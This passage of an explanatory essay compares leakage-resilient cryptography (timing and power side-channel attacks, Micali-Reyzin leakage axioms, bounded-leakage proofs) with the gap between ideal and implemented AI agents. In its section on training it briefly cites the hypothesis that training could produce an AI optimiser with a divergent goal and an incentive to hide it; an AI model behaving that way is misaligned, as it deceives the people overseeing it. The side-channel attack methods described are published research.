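# Leakage-resilient cryptography as a model for how agent theory could treat implementations

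## What do leaking devices and embedded agents have in common?

Leakage-resilient cryptography deals with devices that reveal part of their secrets while they work. A cryptographic algorithm is mathematical, but it has to run on a chip, which takes time, draws current and gives off radiation. Cryptographers call such an effect a side channel when it reveals something that the algorithm's stated output does not. In 2003 they began to include side channels in their definitions of security and to prove that certain algorithms remain secure as long as the leakage stays within a stated limit.

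The theory of AI agents has a similar gap between what it describes and what people build. Decision theory and reinforcement learning (the study of systems that learn from reward) describe an ideal agent with a fixed decision rule and fixed inputs and outputs. Engineers run an implementation of the agent, which is a trained program on physical hardware. The implementation is part of the world it acts on, other things in that world can read or alter it, and training may have given it habits nobody intended. It is an open question whether agent theorists could treat this gap as the cryptographers treated theirs.

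### Security as a game

Cryptographers usually define security by means of a game. Shoup (2004), in *Sequences of Games*, describes the standard form: an adversary exchanges messages with an honest party, the challenger, and the definition names an event that would count as a win. Take public-key encryption, where anybody can encrypt with a public key but only the holder of the matching secret key can decrypt. The game runs like this:

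1. The challenger generates a pair of keys and gives the adversary the public one.
2. The adversary chooses two messages.
3. The challenger tosses a fair coin to pick one of the two, encrypts it and hands over the ciphertext.
4. The adversary guesses which message it was.

The adversary's advantage is |Pr[correct guess] − 1/2|, since a blind guess is right half the time. The scheme is secure in this sense if every efficient adversary has a negligible advantage. An adversary is efficient if it runs in time polynomial in the security parameter *n*, which one can think of as the length of the key. An advantage is negligible if it eventually falls below the inverse of every polynomial in *n*, so 2⁻ⁿ is negligible but 1/n¹⁰ is not.

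Shoup's first worked proof is about ElGamal encryption. The secret key is a number *x*, and the public key is γˣ, where γ is a publicly known element of a group (for instance, the non-zero whole numbers modulo a prime, under multiplication). To encrypt a message, the sender picks a random *y* and sends γʸ together with the message multiplied by γˣʸ. The receiver raises γʸ to the power *x* to get γˣʸ, then divides it out to recover the message.

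Now suppose the challenger multiplies the message by a random group element instead of γˣʸ. The ciphertext then carries no information about the coin toss, so the adversary wins exactly half the time. An adversary who won the original game noticeably more often than that could therefore tell γˣʸ from a random element. Cryptographers assume that no efficient algorithm can do this (the Decisional Diffie-Hellman assumption), and the scheme is secure if they are right.

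The proof is correct, but the adversary in the game sees only a public key and a ciphertext, and cannot measure running time or power consumption. *On Leakage-Resilient Cryptography* (Rothblum, 2012) describes the general convention that everyone may know the algorithm, while its keys, random choices and internal computations stay hidden.

### Opening the box with a stopwatch

Kocher's 1996 paper *Timing Attacks on Implementations of Diffie-Hellman, RSA, DSS, and Other Systems* showed how to recover a secret key by measuring how long a device takes to use it. The attack targets the step of raising a known number *y* to a secret power *x*, modulo a public number *n*, which many cryptosystems use, including in ElGamal decryption.

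A simple program for this goes through the binary digits of *x* one at a time and keeps a running value, which starts at 1. If the digit is 1, the program multiplies the running value by *y*. If the digit is 0, it skips the multiplication. Unless that was the last digit, it then squares the running value and goes on to the next one.

Suppose an attacker already knows that the first two digits are 1 and 0. After the first digit, the running value is *y*, which the device squares to get *y*². Because the second digit is 0, the device squares again without multiplying by *y*, giving *y*⁴. The attacker knows *y*, so they can compute all this without the device. The device then multiplies *y*⁴ by *y* only if the third digit is 1.

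Modular multiplication takes slightly longer for some numbers than for others, and someone who knows the device's design can work out which. Kocher starts with an extreme case, in which a few multiplications take longer than an entire ordinary exponentiation. The attacker looks at values of *y* for which multiplying *y*⁴ by *y* should be very slow. If the device ever finishes quickly on one of them, it skipped the multiplication and the third digit is 0. If it is slow on all of them, the digit is probably 1. The attacker then uses the same recorded times to find the fourth digit.

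Real multiplications vary much less than that. On a 120-MHz Pentium, Kocher measured an average of about 1,168 microseconds for one modular multiplication, with a standard deviation of 12. A whole exponentiation took about 420,000 microseconds, with a standard deviation of 235. A single digit therefore has a small effect on the total, and the attacker needs statistics to detect it. For each possible value of the next digit, the attacker subtracts the predicted time of that step from every measured total. The remaining times vary less if the guess is correct, because the subtraction removes a real source of variation, and more if it is wrong, because the subtracted times are irrelevant. With 250 timings, the correct guess left the smaller variation in 2,168 of 2,450 comparisons, or about 88%. (The software he tested handled the digits in pairs, which changes the details of the calculation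 but not the method.) The attacker can also detect earlier errors, because after one wrong digit the later predictions no longer correlate with the measured times.

Kocher thought it would be hard to prevent timing attacks by making every operation take the same time, because compilers, memory caches and processor instructions all introduce variations. Adding random delays gives limited protection, because the number of measurements an attacker needs grows only with about the square of the noise. In his example, an attack that needs 1,000 timings against a device whose times vary by 10 milliseconds would need about ten million if the designer added random delays with a standard deviation of one second. He preferred "blinding", in which the device multiplies the input by a secret random factor and corrects the result afterwards, so the attacker doesn't know which number the device is raising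 to the power *x*. But he conceded that blinding does not provably prevent timing attacks.

Three years later, in *Differential Power Analysis*, Kocher, Jaffe and Jun put a small resistor in a smart card's power line and recorded the current. Suitable recording equipment cost less than 400 dollars. Some secrets were visible in the recordings by eye, because a processor that jumps for one value of a key bit but not the other draws a different pattern of current in each case.

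For the rest they used averages. Their main example was the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a widely used cipher of the time with a 56-bit key. The attacker guesses six bits of the key, calculates what one bit inside the chip would have been during each recorded encryption if the guess were right, and sorts the recordings into two piles by that bit. If the guess is wrong, the sorting is more or less random, and the difference between the piles' averages shrinks towards zero as recordings accumulate. If the guess is right, the difference has spikes at the moments when the chip handled that bit. Doing this eight times yields 48 bits of the key, and the attacker finds the other eight by trying all the possibilities. In one of their measurements, the effect of the bit was about 40 microamperes, several times smaller than the ordinary variation at that point, but it stood out clearly after averaging.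 They reported extracting keys from almost 50 different products.

None of this refuted a theorem. In Rothblum's retrospective diagnosis, the fault lay in modelling the algorithm as an opaque box. Kocher and colleagues had already sketched a remedy in which the designer of a cryptosystem states which leakage functions it can survive and at what rate, engineers build hardware that stays within those limits, and reviewers check the finished device against the assumptions. A leakage function takes the device's internal state as input, and the adversary learns its output. The sketch lacked a definition of security that would allow proofs. *Physically Observable Cryptography* (Micali and Reyzin, 2003) supplied one, built on five axioms about how computation leaks.

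### The ideal agent

Agent theory also has sealed-box models. The clearest example is AIXI, a mathematical model of a perfectly rational learner that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) describes an agent as a system with an input stream and an output stream. At every step the agent sends out an action, and the environment sends back an observation and a reward. The agent tries to maximize its total reward in an unknown environment.

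AIXI deals with that ignorance by considering every computer program that could be producing its observations. Each program gets a weight that depends on its length: a program of 10 bits counts for 1/1,024, one of 20 bits for about a millionth. Programs that disagree with what has happened so far drop out. AIXI then takes the action with the highest expected reward, on the understanding that it will choose equally well at every later step. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, write the rule for the action at step *k*, with *m* as the last step, as

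$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} [r_k + \cdots + r_m] \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1 \ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1 r_1 \ldots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum adds up the weights of all programs *q* that return exactly the observations *o* and rewards *r* when a universal computer *U* runs them on the actions *a*₁ to *a*ₘ. The length of *q* in bits is ℓ(*q*). The square brackets contain the reward still to come. The alternating sums average over the environment's possible responses, and the maxima pick the best action at each turn.

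AIXI is uncomputable, so nobody can run it, but it is valuable as a very general standard. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, an earlier exposition, presents AIXI as making only one assumption about the environment, that it is sampled from a computable distribution.

But the formula's structure also assumes that the program *q* only takes in actions and returns observations and rewards, so nothing that happens inside *q* can change the rule outside it that picks the actions. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to somebody playing a video game, who sees the screen and presses the buttons and has no reason to think the game is running his own brain. If a machine that approximates AIXI evaluates a plan that ends with a rock falling on half of its memory, the formula values that plan as if an undamaged agent would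 still pick the best action at every step after the rock lands.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) finds that standard reinforcement learning, like AIXI, treats an agent's policy as separate from the world the agent inhabits. It also shows that removing this boundary can reverse the recommended action. In its example, two identical copies of an AI system play a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Classical game theory treats their choices as independent and prescribes defection. A copy that models itself as part of the world can treat its own choice as evidence about what the other will do, and cooperate. Decision theorists still disagree about which choice is rational.

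### How real agents cross the boundary

Demski and Garrabrant call an agent "embedded" when it is a physical part of the environment it acts on, and they list four complications that this causes.

- An embedded agent has no well-defined input and output channels, so nothing separates the effects that count as its actions from all its other effects on the world.
- It is smaller than its environment, so it cannot hold a complete and accurate model of that environment.
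- It can reason about itself and change itself, so the rule that governs it tomorrow may differ from the rule that governs it today.
- It consists of the same sort of parts as the rest of the world, and those parts can break, change or work at cross purposes.

They warn that the items on the list overlap. For instance, an environment much larger than the agent may contain copies of it, which makes it unclear where the agent's output channel ends.

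A cryptographer would immediately recognise the problem with channels. *Humans Are Embedded Agents Too*, an online essay that applies the list to people, describes an AI system that learns what its operator wants from a keyboard, which a cat sometimes walks across. A programmer can add a filter for cats, but it may also discard something odd but important that the operator really typed. No physical object corresponds exactly to the operator's output channel. The essay also notes that lying is hard for people because they share one physical world, with side-channels (the essay's word) that leak information. Similarly, the designers of a smart card took the ciphertext to be its output, but the current in the power line was output too. The other three complications look less like leakage, and they may need different treatment or be impossible to treat.

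### What training adds

All four complications would apply to an agent written by hand. Developers train most present-day AI systems instead, using a procedure that adjusts a large set of numbers until the system scores well on some objective. Training introduces another difference from the ideal, the training artifact, which is a feature of the system's behaviour that results from how it was trained and that the intended objective did not require.

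If developers reward a warehouse robot for reaching its charging station, and the station stands against the north wall in every training warehouse, the robot may learn to go to the north wall. In a new warehouse with the station to the south, it would then drive to the wrong place. Nothing in the objective refers to walls, and tests in the training warehouses would not have exposed the habit.

Demski and Garrabrant describe a more worrying possibility. In practice, they write, optimisation means finding things one does not understand and checking whether they achieve the goal. A search over a rich enough space may find something that is itself an optimiser, with a goal slightly different from the intended one and an incentive to hide the difference. Their argument is theoretical, and the robot above could go wrong without such a hidden goal.

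The comparison with a leaking chip is slightly inexact here. A leaking smart card still returns the right ciphertext and leaks information in addition to it, whereas the robot's artifact is in the output itself.

### Theorem and object

In both fields, theorems describe an abstract object that differs from the physical one. Shoup proves ElGamal secure against an adversary who sees only public keys and ciphertexts, but a real attacker can also measure how long the computation takes. Hutter's results hold for an agent outside its world, while every agent built in practice is part of its world.

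One response is to replace the abstract object with a better one. Much of the work that Wyeth and Hutter survey does this. For example, in a version of AIXI built on "reflective oracles", the agent's hypotheses can describe the agent itself. Wyeth and Hutter think highly of this version, but it still assumes unlimited computing power. In the most extreme proposal, by Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring, the agent is just some bits on the tape of the computer that runs the universe. This seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but it assumes so little that Wyeth and Hutter doubt it is a useful theory of intelligence.

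The cryptographers kept their abstract algorithm, added a limited leakage function to the game, and set out to prove that the adversary's advantage stays negligible within that limit. A matching theorem about agents would be that an implementation still does nearly what the ideal agent would do, provided that its physical surroundings or its training make it depart from the ideal by no more than a stated limit. To state such a theorem, somebody would have to decide how to measure the departure and what should replace the adversary's advantage. Can agent theorists include the departure in their model in this way, and bound it?

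## How did Micali and Reyzin put the physical device into the definition?

Micali and Reyzin included the physical device's leakage in their model but mostly left it to others to limit that leakage. They chose to work with the strongest adversary they could, one that has access to everything the device leaks and decides at each step what to measure. Limits on how much the adversary may learn in total came with later work. Most of the paper is therefore about what a leak is and which familiar theorems still hold when an adversary can observe the device. The paper won the first Test of Time award of the Theory of Cryptography Conference (IACR, 2015).

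### Five axioms about leaking

The model starts from five informal claims about physics:

1. Computation leaks information, and nothing else does.
2. The same computation leaks different information on different computers.
3. What leaks depends on what the adversary chooses to measure.
4. Leakage is local: a component leaks in the same way whatever ran before it started and whatever runs after it stops.
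5. An efficient algorithm could calculate everything that leaks from the internal state of the computer, the choice of measurement and some random noise.

The first axiom is the boldest. It means that data can leak whenever a machine reads them or works on them, but that data lying untouched in storage are perfectly safe. Micali and Reyzin argue that some security of this kind is mandatory, because a patient adversary would otherwise win. Suppose a stored bit gives off a faint signal, and each independent reading of it is right 51% of the time. A single reading is nearly worthless, but the majority of 22,500 readings is right more than 99.8% of the time. No cleverness in the algorithm helps if the secret just sits there and leaks. (The argument only covers a secret that never changes. *Overcoming the Hole in the Bucket* later described schemes that keep updating the key and tolerate leakage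 from the whole secret memory.)

An engineer might object that ordinary computers are always moving data. Working memory has to rewrite its contents many times a second to keep them, and processors automatically copy data into caches. Micali and Reyzin reply that the model needs only *some* storage that doesn't leak when idle. If the working memory leaks, the designer can use the hard disk, and if that leaks too, flash memory. The reply is fair as far as the logic goes, but it leaves the designer to find such storage, and later measurements on real chips cast doubt on the axiom.

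In *Securing Computation Against Continuous Leakage*, Goldwasser and Rothblum restate the first axiom in a form that is easier to use. They divide a computation into steps. At each step, the adversary may learn the value of a leakage function applied only to the data that step uses. The axiom therefore restricts the function's *input* but not the length of its output.

Suppose a device holds a secret key and a ciphertext. If one leakage function took both as input, it could decrypt the ciphertext and leak the message. A one-bit message would take only one bit of leakage. If no step of the computation uses both, the adversary has to choose one function for the key and another for the ciphertext, and neither function can decrypt the ciphertext.

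The axiom doesn't define what counts as one step. Goldwasser and Rothblum note that a step is the computation of a whole block in one well-known stream cipher (a cipher that produces a long sequence of key material block by block), and of a whole signature in a signature scheme. Larger steps give a stronger guarantee because the leakage function is applied to more data at once. Ideally, it would be applied to the entire memory. They leave it to the programmer to divide the computation into steps.

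Many other cryptographers adopted the axiom. *Cryptography Against Continuous Memory Attacks* calls it a popular assumption but also a non-trivial restriction, and aims to do without it. As recently as 2025, *Quantum Computational Unpredictability Entropy and Quantum Leakage Resilience* used a quantum version, in which leakage occurs during active computation but not during storage.

Micali and Reyzin include the second axiom because an algorithm is only a set of instructions, which doesn't determine what a device running it will leak. One manufacturer may wrap a chip in lead to block its radiation, while another may give it an internal battery to hide how much current it draws. On the first chip, an operation on two bits might then reveal whether both are 1, and on the second, the same operation might reveal whether they differ.

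As for the third, an adversary usually cannot observe everything at once. A probe over one corner of a chip cannot also be over another. Some measurements are also noisy or disturb what they measure. The adversary therefore has to choose what to measure, but it may choose afresh at every step, using what it has already seen.

Micali and Reyzin regard some version of the fourth axiom as mandatory too. Cryptographers build large systems out of small components and prove things about the whole from facts about the parts. If a component leaked differently depending on what surrounded it, a fact about the component alone would be useless. In their example, one company makes a properly shielded device, and a second company that installs it in its computers must not damage the shielding. The axiom also implies that the adversary cannot measure a step after it is over, unless the machine still holds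 the same data.

The fifth axiom requires that whatever a computer leaks can be computed efficiently from its internal state. A computer that holds an ElGamal public key γˣ but not *x* therefore can't leak *x*, because computing *x* from γˣ is a hard mathematical problem. The axiom is also technically useful because an adversary who already knows everything inside a machine can calculate the leakage, and so gains nothing by observing it.

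### A machine and its leakage function

The Turing machine, the usual mathematical model of a computer, is awkward here because it has a single state. If leakage can depend on that whole state, all of the machine's data counts as in use. Micali and Reyzin replace it with a collection of smaller machines that call each other as subroutines and share a memory. Each machine can reach only the parts of the memory that its caller has opened to it. A main program can give a subroutine the address of a secret without reading the secret itself, so the main program cannot leak it.

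A physical machine is then a pair

$$P = (L, A)$$

where *A* is one of these abstract machines and *L* is its leakage function. The function takes three inputs:

$$L(C, M, R)$$

*C* is the current configuration of *A*, which includes everything measurable in principle, such as the contents of its registers and the instruction it is about to carry out. *M* is the setting of the adversary's measuring equipment. *R* is a string of random bits that nobody controls and the adversary doesn't see.

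For example, the power a chip draws often depends on how many 1s are in the register it is using. One could model that by letting *M* name a register and *L* return the number of 1s in it, plus an error that depends on *R*. If the register contains 10110010, the adversary might get 4.3 the first time it measures and 3.8 the second time.

Each axiom corresponds to something in this notation. *C* covers only the currently active machine (axiom 1). *L* is attached to the device, so the same *A* can appear in many pairs (axiom 2). The adversary supplies *M* (axiom 3). Earlier events can affect *L*'s output only through *C* (axiom 4), and *L* must be computable in polynomial time (axiom 5).

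An attack has two phases. In the first, the adversary watches the device run:

1. The adversary chooses a measurement *M*₁.
2. The device carries out one step from its configuration *C*₁, and the adversary receives *L*(*C*₁, *M*₁, *R*₁).
3. The adversary thinks about the result, for as long as an efficient algorithm can, and chooses *M*₂.
4. This goes on, with new noise every time, until the device halts.

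In the second phase, the adversary keeps what it observed in the first and plays an ordinary security game of the kind Shoup describes. The old definitions remain, preceded by a period of observation. Goldwasser and Rothblum thought there were nearly as many leakage models as papers about them, but they found that perhaps everybody agreed on one point: a measurement is an efficiently computable function of the internal state, and the adversary picks the function.

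### The logical trap

The simplest thing to protect is a one-way function *f*, which is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Given *f*(*x*) for a random *x*, any efficient algorithm has at most a negligible chance of finding an input that *f* maps to *f*(*x*). The standard candidate is raising γ to the power *x*. What would it mean for a function to stay one-way while someone watches a computer evaluate it?

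Micali and Reyzin point out that no function *f* would count as physically one-way if it had to stay hard to reverse on *every* device that computes it. One possible device has *L*(*C*, *M*, *R*) = *C*, and so displays its whole internal state, including *x*.

The definition would be much too easy to satisfy if it instead required only that *f* stay hard to reverse on *some* device. One could pair any ordinary one-way function with a leakage function that always returns nothing, and the pair would be mathematically valid whether or not anybody could build such a device. Every one-way function would therefore be physically one-way, and the new definition would add nothing to the old one.

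Micali and Reyzin define one-wayness as a property of the pair *P* = (*L*, *A*) rather than of a function, so it belongs to a particular device. Whether anyone can build a device that leaks less than everything is a separate question. The assumption that someone can is a bit like the Decisional Diffie-Hellman assumption, which is also unproven, but a mathematician might one day prove Decisional Diffie-Hellman, whereas no mathematical proof can show that a physical chip keeps anything secret.

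As a result, the theorems all have the form "if engineers can supply a component with one property, then cryptographers can build a device with another." A theorem about agents would probably need a similar form. A claim that a decision rule survives being implemented should specify the implementation, because for any rule there is an implementation that doesn't follow it.

### Minimal, durable and maximal

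Micali and Reyzin define three grades of one-way device.

A **minimal** one-way function is a device that survives being watched once. Somebody picks a random *x* of *k* bits, and the adversary watches *P* compute *f*(*x*). The adversary then receives *f*(*x*) and names a value *z*. The device is minimal one-way if, for every efficient adversary,

$$\Pr[f(z) = f(x)]$$

is negligible in *k*.

A one-way function is **durable** if an adversary still fails to invert it after watching *P* compute *f*(*x*) on the same *x* any polynomial number of times, with different measurements each time.

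A **maximal** one-way function leaks nothing about its input. Its leakage does not depend on *x* at all, so watching it only tells the adversary things like the fact that it is running. (One can relax this a little, and ask only that no efficient adversary can tell the leakage from one input apart from the leakage from another.)

Every maximal device is durable and every durable device is minimal, but the converses are false. For example, a device might read its whole input in a single step, during which the adversary can see either the left half of *x* or the right half. If *f* is still hard to reverse for somebody who knows half of *x*, this device is minimal but not durable, because an adversary who watches two runs can see the left half in the first and the right half in the second. Repeated runs can also overcome noise. Kocher and colleagues had to average many recordings of a smart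 card using the same key before they could see anything, and a guarantee that covers only one run doesn't protect against that attack.

A one-way *permutation* is a one-way function in which every string is the output of exactly one input, and that input has the same length. The theorems about generators concern one-way permutations.

### What goes wrong with the old theorems

If *f* is a one-way permutation in the traditional sense, one can safely apply it repeatedly. Suppose one picks a random *x* and computes *f*(*x*), then *f*(*f*(*x*)). Since *f* is a permutation, *f*(*x*) is as random as *x*, so somebody who sees only *f*(*f*(*x*)) cannot find *f*(*x*), let alone *x*.

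Minimal one-way permutations cannot be chained in this way. Under the definition, the adversary receives *f*(*x*) at the end anyway, so a minimal device may leak its entire output while it works. This does no harm in a single run, but in a chain of two, the first run can reveal *f*(*x*), which was supposed to be hard to find from *f*(*f*(*x*)). The starting value *x* is still safe, because an adversary who knows *f*(*x*) can calculate whatever the second run would leak. But the chain is unsuitable if *f*(*x*) must also stay secret.

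Pseudorandom generators need exactly that. A pseudorandom generator is an algorithm that stretches a short random string, the seed, into a much longer string that is supposed to be as good as random. Cryptographers have two ways of making "as good as random" precise:

- The output is *unpredictable* if an adversary who has seen the first several bits cannot guess the next one with a chance noticeably better than one half.
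- The output is *indistinguishable* from random if an adversary who receives either the generator's output or a truly random string of the same length cannot tell which it has.

Andrew Yao showed in 1982 that unpredictability and indistinguishability are equivalent, and cryptographers have switched between them freely since. This is convenient because indistinguishability is usually the property they want, but unpredictability is usually easier to prove.

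Because the device leaks, both definitions have to let the adversary observe the generator as it runs. For unpredictability, the adversary watches the generator produce some number of bits and then has to guess the next one. For indistinguishability, it watches the whole run, then receives either the real output or an unrelated random string and has to tell which it was given.

The equivalence now fails, for example with a generator that sends a pulse down its power line whenever it outputs a 1. If the generator was unpredictable before, it still is, because the pulses only repeat bits it has already output. But an adversary can easily distinguish its output from a random string by recording the pulses and checking whether they match the string it has been given.

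Unpredictability is enough when the generator's bits become public as soon as they appear, as when a server sends out random challenges. But if someone hides a message by combining it with the output bit by bit, anyone who recorded the pulses can undo the combination and read the message.

### Two theorems, and a generator that runs backwards

The traditional construction, due to Manuel Blum and Silvio Micali, repeatedly applies a one-way permutation *f* to a random seed *x*₀, so that *x*ᵢ₊₁ = *f*(*x*ᵢ). From each value the generator extracts one *hard-core bit*, a bit that is easy to compute from *x*ᵢ but impossible to guess noticeably better than chance from *f*(*x*ᵢ). When *f* raises a number to the power *x* modulo a large prime, one such bit is whether *x* is in the upper half of its range. Goldreich and Levin showed in 1989 how to get a hard-core bit from any one-way function by slightly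 modifying the function.

Micali and Reyzin prove that a maximal one-way permutation is enough to build an unpredictable generator with output of any polynomial length. Only the component that computes *f* has to be free of leaks. The order in which the generator outputs its bits matters because the component that extracts the hard-core bit may leak everything it accesses.

A toy example shows why. Let *f*(*x*) be 2ˣ modulo 11, which permutes the numbers from 1 to 10, and start from 2. The chain is

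$$2 \to 4 \to 5 \to 10$$

Let the extracted bit be 1 for numbers above 5, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the generator released its bits in the natural order. To get the first bit, the extracting component has to read the number 2, which it may leak. The adversary can then compute 4, 5 and 10, and so knows all the remaining bits in advance.

So the generator goes the other way:

1. It computes the whole chain first. The component that does this leaks nothing, and the finished values go into storage, where the first axiom protects them.
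2. It extracts the bit from the last value, 10, and releases it. The adversary may now know the number 10.
3. It extracts the bit from 5 and releases it, then does the same for 4, and then for 2.

Before each release, the adversary may know every value further along the chain, and it has to guess a hard-core bit of the value just before them. To guess that bit from 10, it would need to know something about which power of 2 gives 10 modulo 11. This is easy with a prime as small as 11, but nobody knows an efficient method for a prime of several hundred digits. An adversary that could guess the next bit noticeably better than chance could also guess a hard-core bit of *x* from *f*(*x*), so *f* would not be one-way.

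Without leakage, the direction doesn't affect security, because by Yao's theorem a string that nobody can predict from left to right is also unpredictable from right to left. A designer working from the old theory would have had no reason to prefer the slower version, which must compute the whole chain before it can release any bits.

The generator is not indistinguishable from random, however, because the extracting component may leak each bit as it computes it. A second theorem uses a stronger assumption to prove that **the generator is indistinguishable from random if the hard-core bit can also be extracted without any leakage**. In that case, nothing the adversary observes depends on the seed, so observing the computation gives it no advantage and the traditional proof applies.

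The first theorem reduces the area that needs perfect shielding to one component, which always does the same job, and lets the rest of the generator leak freely. This helps engineers, who may be able to shield one small circuit heavily. But if the component's leakage depends even slightly on its input in a way that an adversary can detect, the component is not maximal, and neither theorem applies. The weaker grades don't measure how far it falls short. A device that leaks one bit of a 2,048-bit input and one that leaks a thousand can both be durable, as long as both functions remain hard to reverse.

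## What can be proved when the total leakage is bounded?

If an adversary learns at most λ bits about a secret key, its chance of guessing the key grows by a factor of at most 2^λ, whatever those bits are. Using this fact, cryptographers have built encryption schemes that stay secure even when nearly the whole key leaks. Unlike Micali and Reyzin's grades of device, a limit of λ bits measures leakage, and it also covers data that no computation is using.

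A 2008 attack had made it hard to assume that idle data is safe. Alex Halderman and colleagues showed that ordinary memory chips lose their contents gradually over several seconds after the power goes off, so someone with brief access to a computer could recover much of any key that had been in its memory. The attack broke several popular disk-encryption programs, including BitLocker and FileVault.

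### Leakage as a number of bits

*Simultaneous Hardcore Bits and Cryptography Against Memory Attacks* (Akavia, Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan, 2009) added leakage to the usual game for public-key encryption. After receiving the public key and before choosing the two messages, the adversary names any efficiently computable function and receives its value on the secret key. It can do this repeatedly, choosing each function based on earlier answers, until the answers total λ bits. The rest of the game is unchanged.

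The function might return the first λ bits of the key, the number of 1s in it, or the output of a complicated program. If decryption uses no randomness, the function can also compute every intermediate result from the key, so the adversary would gain nothing by inspecting the working memory as well.

The leakage has to stop before the adversary sees the ciphertext, since a single leaked bit could otherwise identify the message. Naor and Segev, in *Public-Key Cryptosystems Resilient to Key Leakage*, therefore regard the restriction as necessary. Some schemes meet a weaker goal instead, guaranteeing that an adversary who gets a few more bits of leakage after seeing the ciphertext learns at most that many bits about the message.

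A key can become useless after only part of it has leaked. In the RSA cryptosystem, the public key contains an *n*-bit product of two secret primes. Ron Rivest and Adi Shamir showed in 1985 that the answers to *n*/3 yes-or-no questions about the primes are enough to find them efficiently, and Ueli Maurer later reduced this to any fixed fraction of *n*, however small. So λ has to be specific to each scheme.

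### Guessing the leakage

Suppose an adversary wins some game with probability *p* when it has λ bits of leakage. A second adversary, with no leakage at all, can toss λ coins, hand the result to the first adversary as if it were the leakage, and copy whatever the first one does. The coins match the real leakage with probability 1/2^λ. When they match, the first adversary wins with probability *p* as usual, so the second wins with probability at least *p*/2^λ. If no adversary without leakage can win with probability greater than ε, then

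$$p \le 2^{\lambda}\,\varepsilon$$

For example, the best chance of guessing a random 128-bit key in one try is 2⁻¹²⁸. After 20 bits of leakage it is at most 2⁻¹⁰⁸. Cryptographers often put this in terms of min-entropy, which is minus the base-2 logarithm of the best chance of guessing a value in one try. If *X* is the secret and *Y* is the leakage, then

$$H_\infty(X \mid Y) \ge H_\infty(X) - \lambda$$

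where the left-hand side uses the adversary's average chance over the possible leakages. The argument uses nothing about the leak except its length, which might appeal to an agent theorist who can't foresee how an implementation will depart from the ideal.

Dodis and Yu (2012), in *Overcoming Weak Expectations*, prove a version for any imperfect key, whether or not leakage caused the imperfection. Take a key *R* of *m* bits that has only *m* − *d* bits of min-entropy. No value of *R* can be more than 2ᵈ times as likely as it would be for a uniformly random key *U*. Let *f*(*r*) be the adversary's chance of winning when the key is *r*. Then

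$$E[f(R)] = \sum_r \Pr[R=r]\,f(r) \le 2^d \sum_r 2^{-m} f(r) = 2^d\,E[f(U)]$$

One of their examples is a code for authenticating a single message. The sender splits the key into halves *u* and *v* and attaches the tag *ux* + *v*, computed in a finite field, to the message *x*. With a uniformly random 256-bit key, a forger succeeds with probability 2⁻¹²⁸. If the key is missing 40 bits of min-entropy, that probability is at most 2⁻⁸⁸. Other cryptographers had already proved this by adapting the original security proof to imperfect keys, but it follows from the inequality in one line.

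If we assume only that ε is negligible, the lemma guarantees security against just a handful of leaked bits, a number that grows like the logarithm of the security parameter. *Survey*, a review of the field by Alwen, Dodis and Wichs, shows why we can't expect more of every scheme. A one-way function may ignore all but a short part of its input, and an adversary who obtains that part can invert the function, however long the rest of the input is.

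Raising γ to the power *x* has no such obvious defect. Nobody knows an attack that exploits leakage from it, but nobody knows how to prove from the usual assumption that it is safe. The proof would have to turn an adversary who inverts the function with leakage into one who inverts it without leakage. The second adversary would have to answer the first one's questions about *x* without knowing *x*, and it can guess a few bits of the answers but not hundreds.

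### Why the one-time pad is different

The one-time pad encrypts a message with a random key of the same length. The sender flips each message bit where the key has a 1. An adversary without the key learns nothing about the message from the ciphertext, so its advantage is exactly zero. But each leaked bit of the key reveals a bit of the message. An adversary who knows the first key bit can choose two messages that differ in their first bit and tell their encryptions apart every time. One leaked bit can therefore more than double an adversary's advantage, since here it raises the advantage from 0 to 1/2.

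The guessing argument can fail in a distinguishing game, where the adversary has to be right more than half the time. Suppose the message is one bit and the adversary guesses the key bit. A correct guess always identifies the message, and a wrong guess always gives the wrong message. The two are equally likely, so the adversary is right only half the time. Wrong guesses about the leakage can completely cancel the advantage from right ones. In a forgery game they do no harm, because the chance of winning can't be negative.

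Dodis and Yu have a separate bound for distinguishing games. Here *f*(*r*) is the adversary's chance of winning with the key *r*, minus one half, so it can be positive or negative. They square it, because squares can't cancel:

$$|E[f(R)]| \le \sqrt{2^d \cdot E[f(U)^2]}$$

For the one-bit pad, *f*(*r*)² is 1/4 for both keys. With *d* = 1 the bound is about 0.71, which is correct but too large to be useful. The bound is useful for encryption schemes that can safely encrypt many messages under one key, because the average squared advantage against them is always small.

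The proof of that runs the adversary twice against the same key. The first run is for practice, with a challenge whose answer is already known, and the second run is on the real challenge. If the practice answer was wrong, one reverses the real answer. Suppose the adversary is right with probability 1/2 + δ for a particular key. The combined procedure is right if the adversary is right both times or wrong both times, which has probability

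$$\left(\tfrac12+\delta\right)^2 + \left(\tfrac12-\delta\right)^2 = \tfrac12 + 2\delta^2$$

An adversary that did very well on some keys and very badly on others would therefore give a successful attack on the scheme without leakage. The practice run needs extra encryptions under the same key, which the one-time pad doesn't allow.

The square root makes the bound much weaker. If the average squared advantage is 2⁻⁸⁰, then 20 bits of leakage raise the bound on the advantage to 2⁻³⁰. In a forgery game with a success probability of 2⁻⁸⁰, the same leakage would raise the bound on that probability only to 2⁻⁶⁰.

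### Extracting a clean key

A randomness extractor can repair the one-time pad if the key is made longer. The extractor takes a secret that is hard to guess but not uniformly random, and a short public random string called a seed, and produces a shorter string that is almost uniform. A string is within ε of uniform if no test, even with unlimited computing power, accepts it with a probability that differs by more than ε from the probability of accepting a truly random string.

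One simple extractor computes each output bit from a random selection of the secret's bits, and outputs 1 if the selection contains an odd number of 1s. The seed specifies the selections. A theorem called the leftover hash lemma shows that the output is within ε of uniform if its length is at most

$$k - 2\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$$

where *k* is the min-entropy that the secret still has.

Suppose two people share a random 1,024-bit key, and an adversary has learned 512 bits about it. By the guessing lemma, the key still has at least 512 bits of min-entropy. They want the output to be within 2⁻⁸⁰ of uniform, which costs 2 × 80 = 160 bits. That leaves

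$$1{,}024 - 512 - 160 = 352$$

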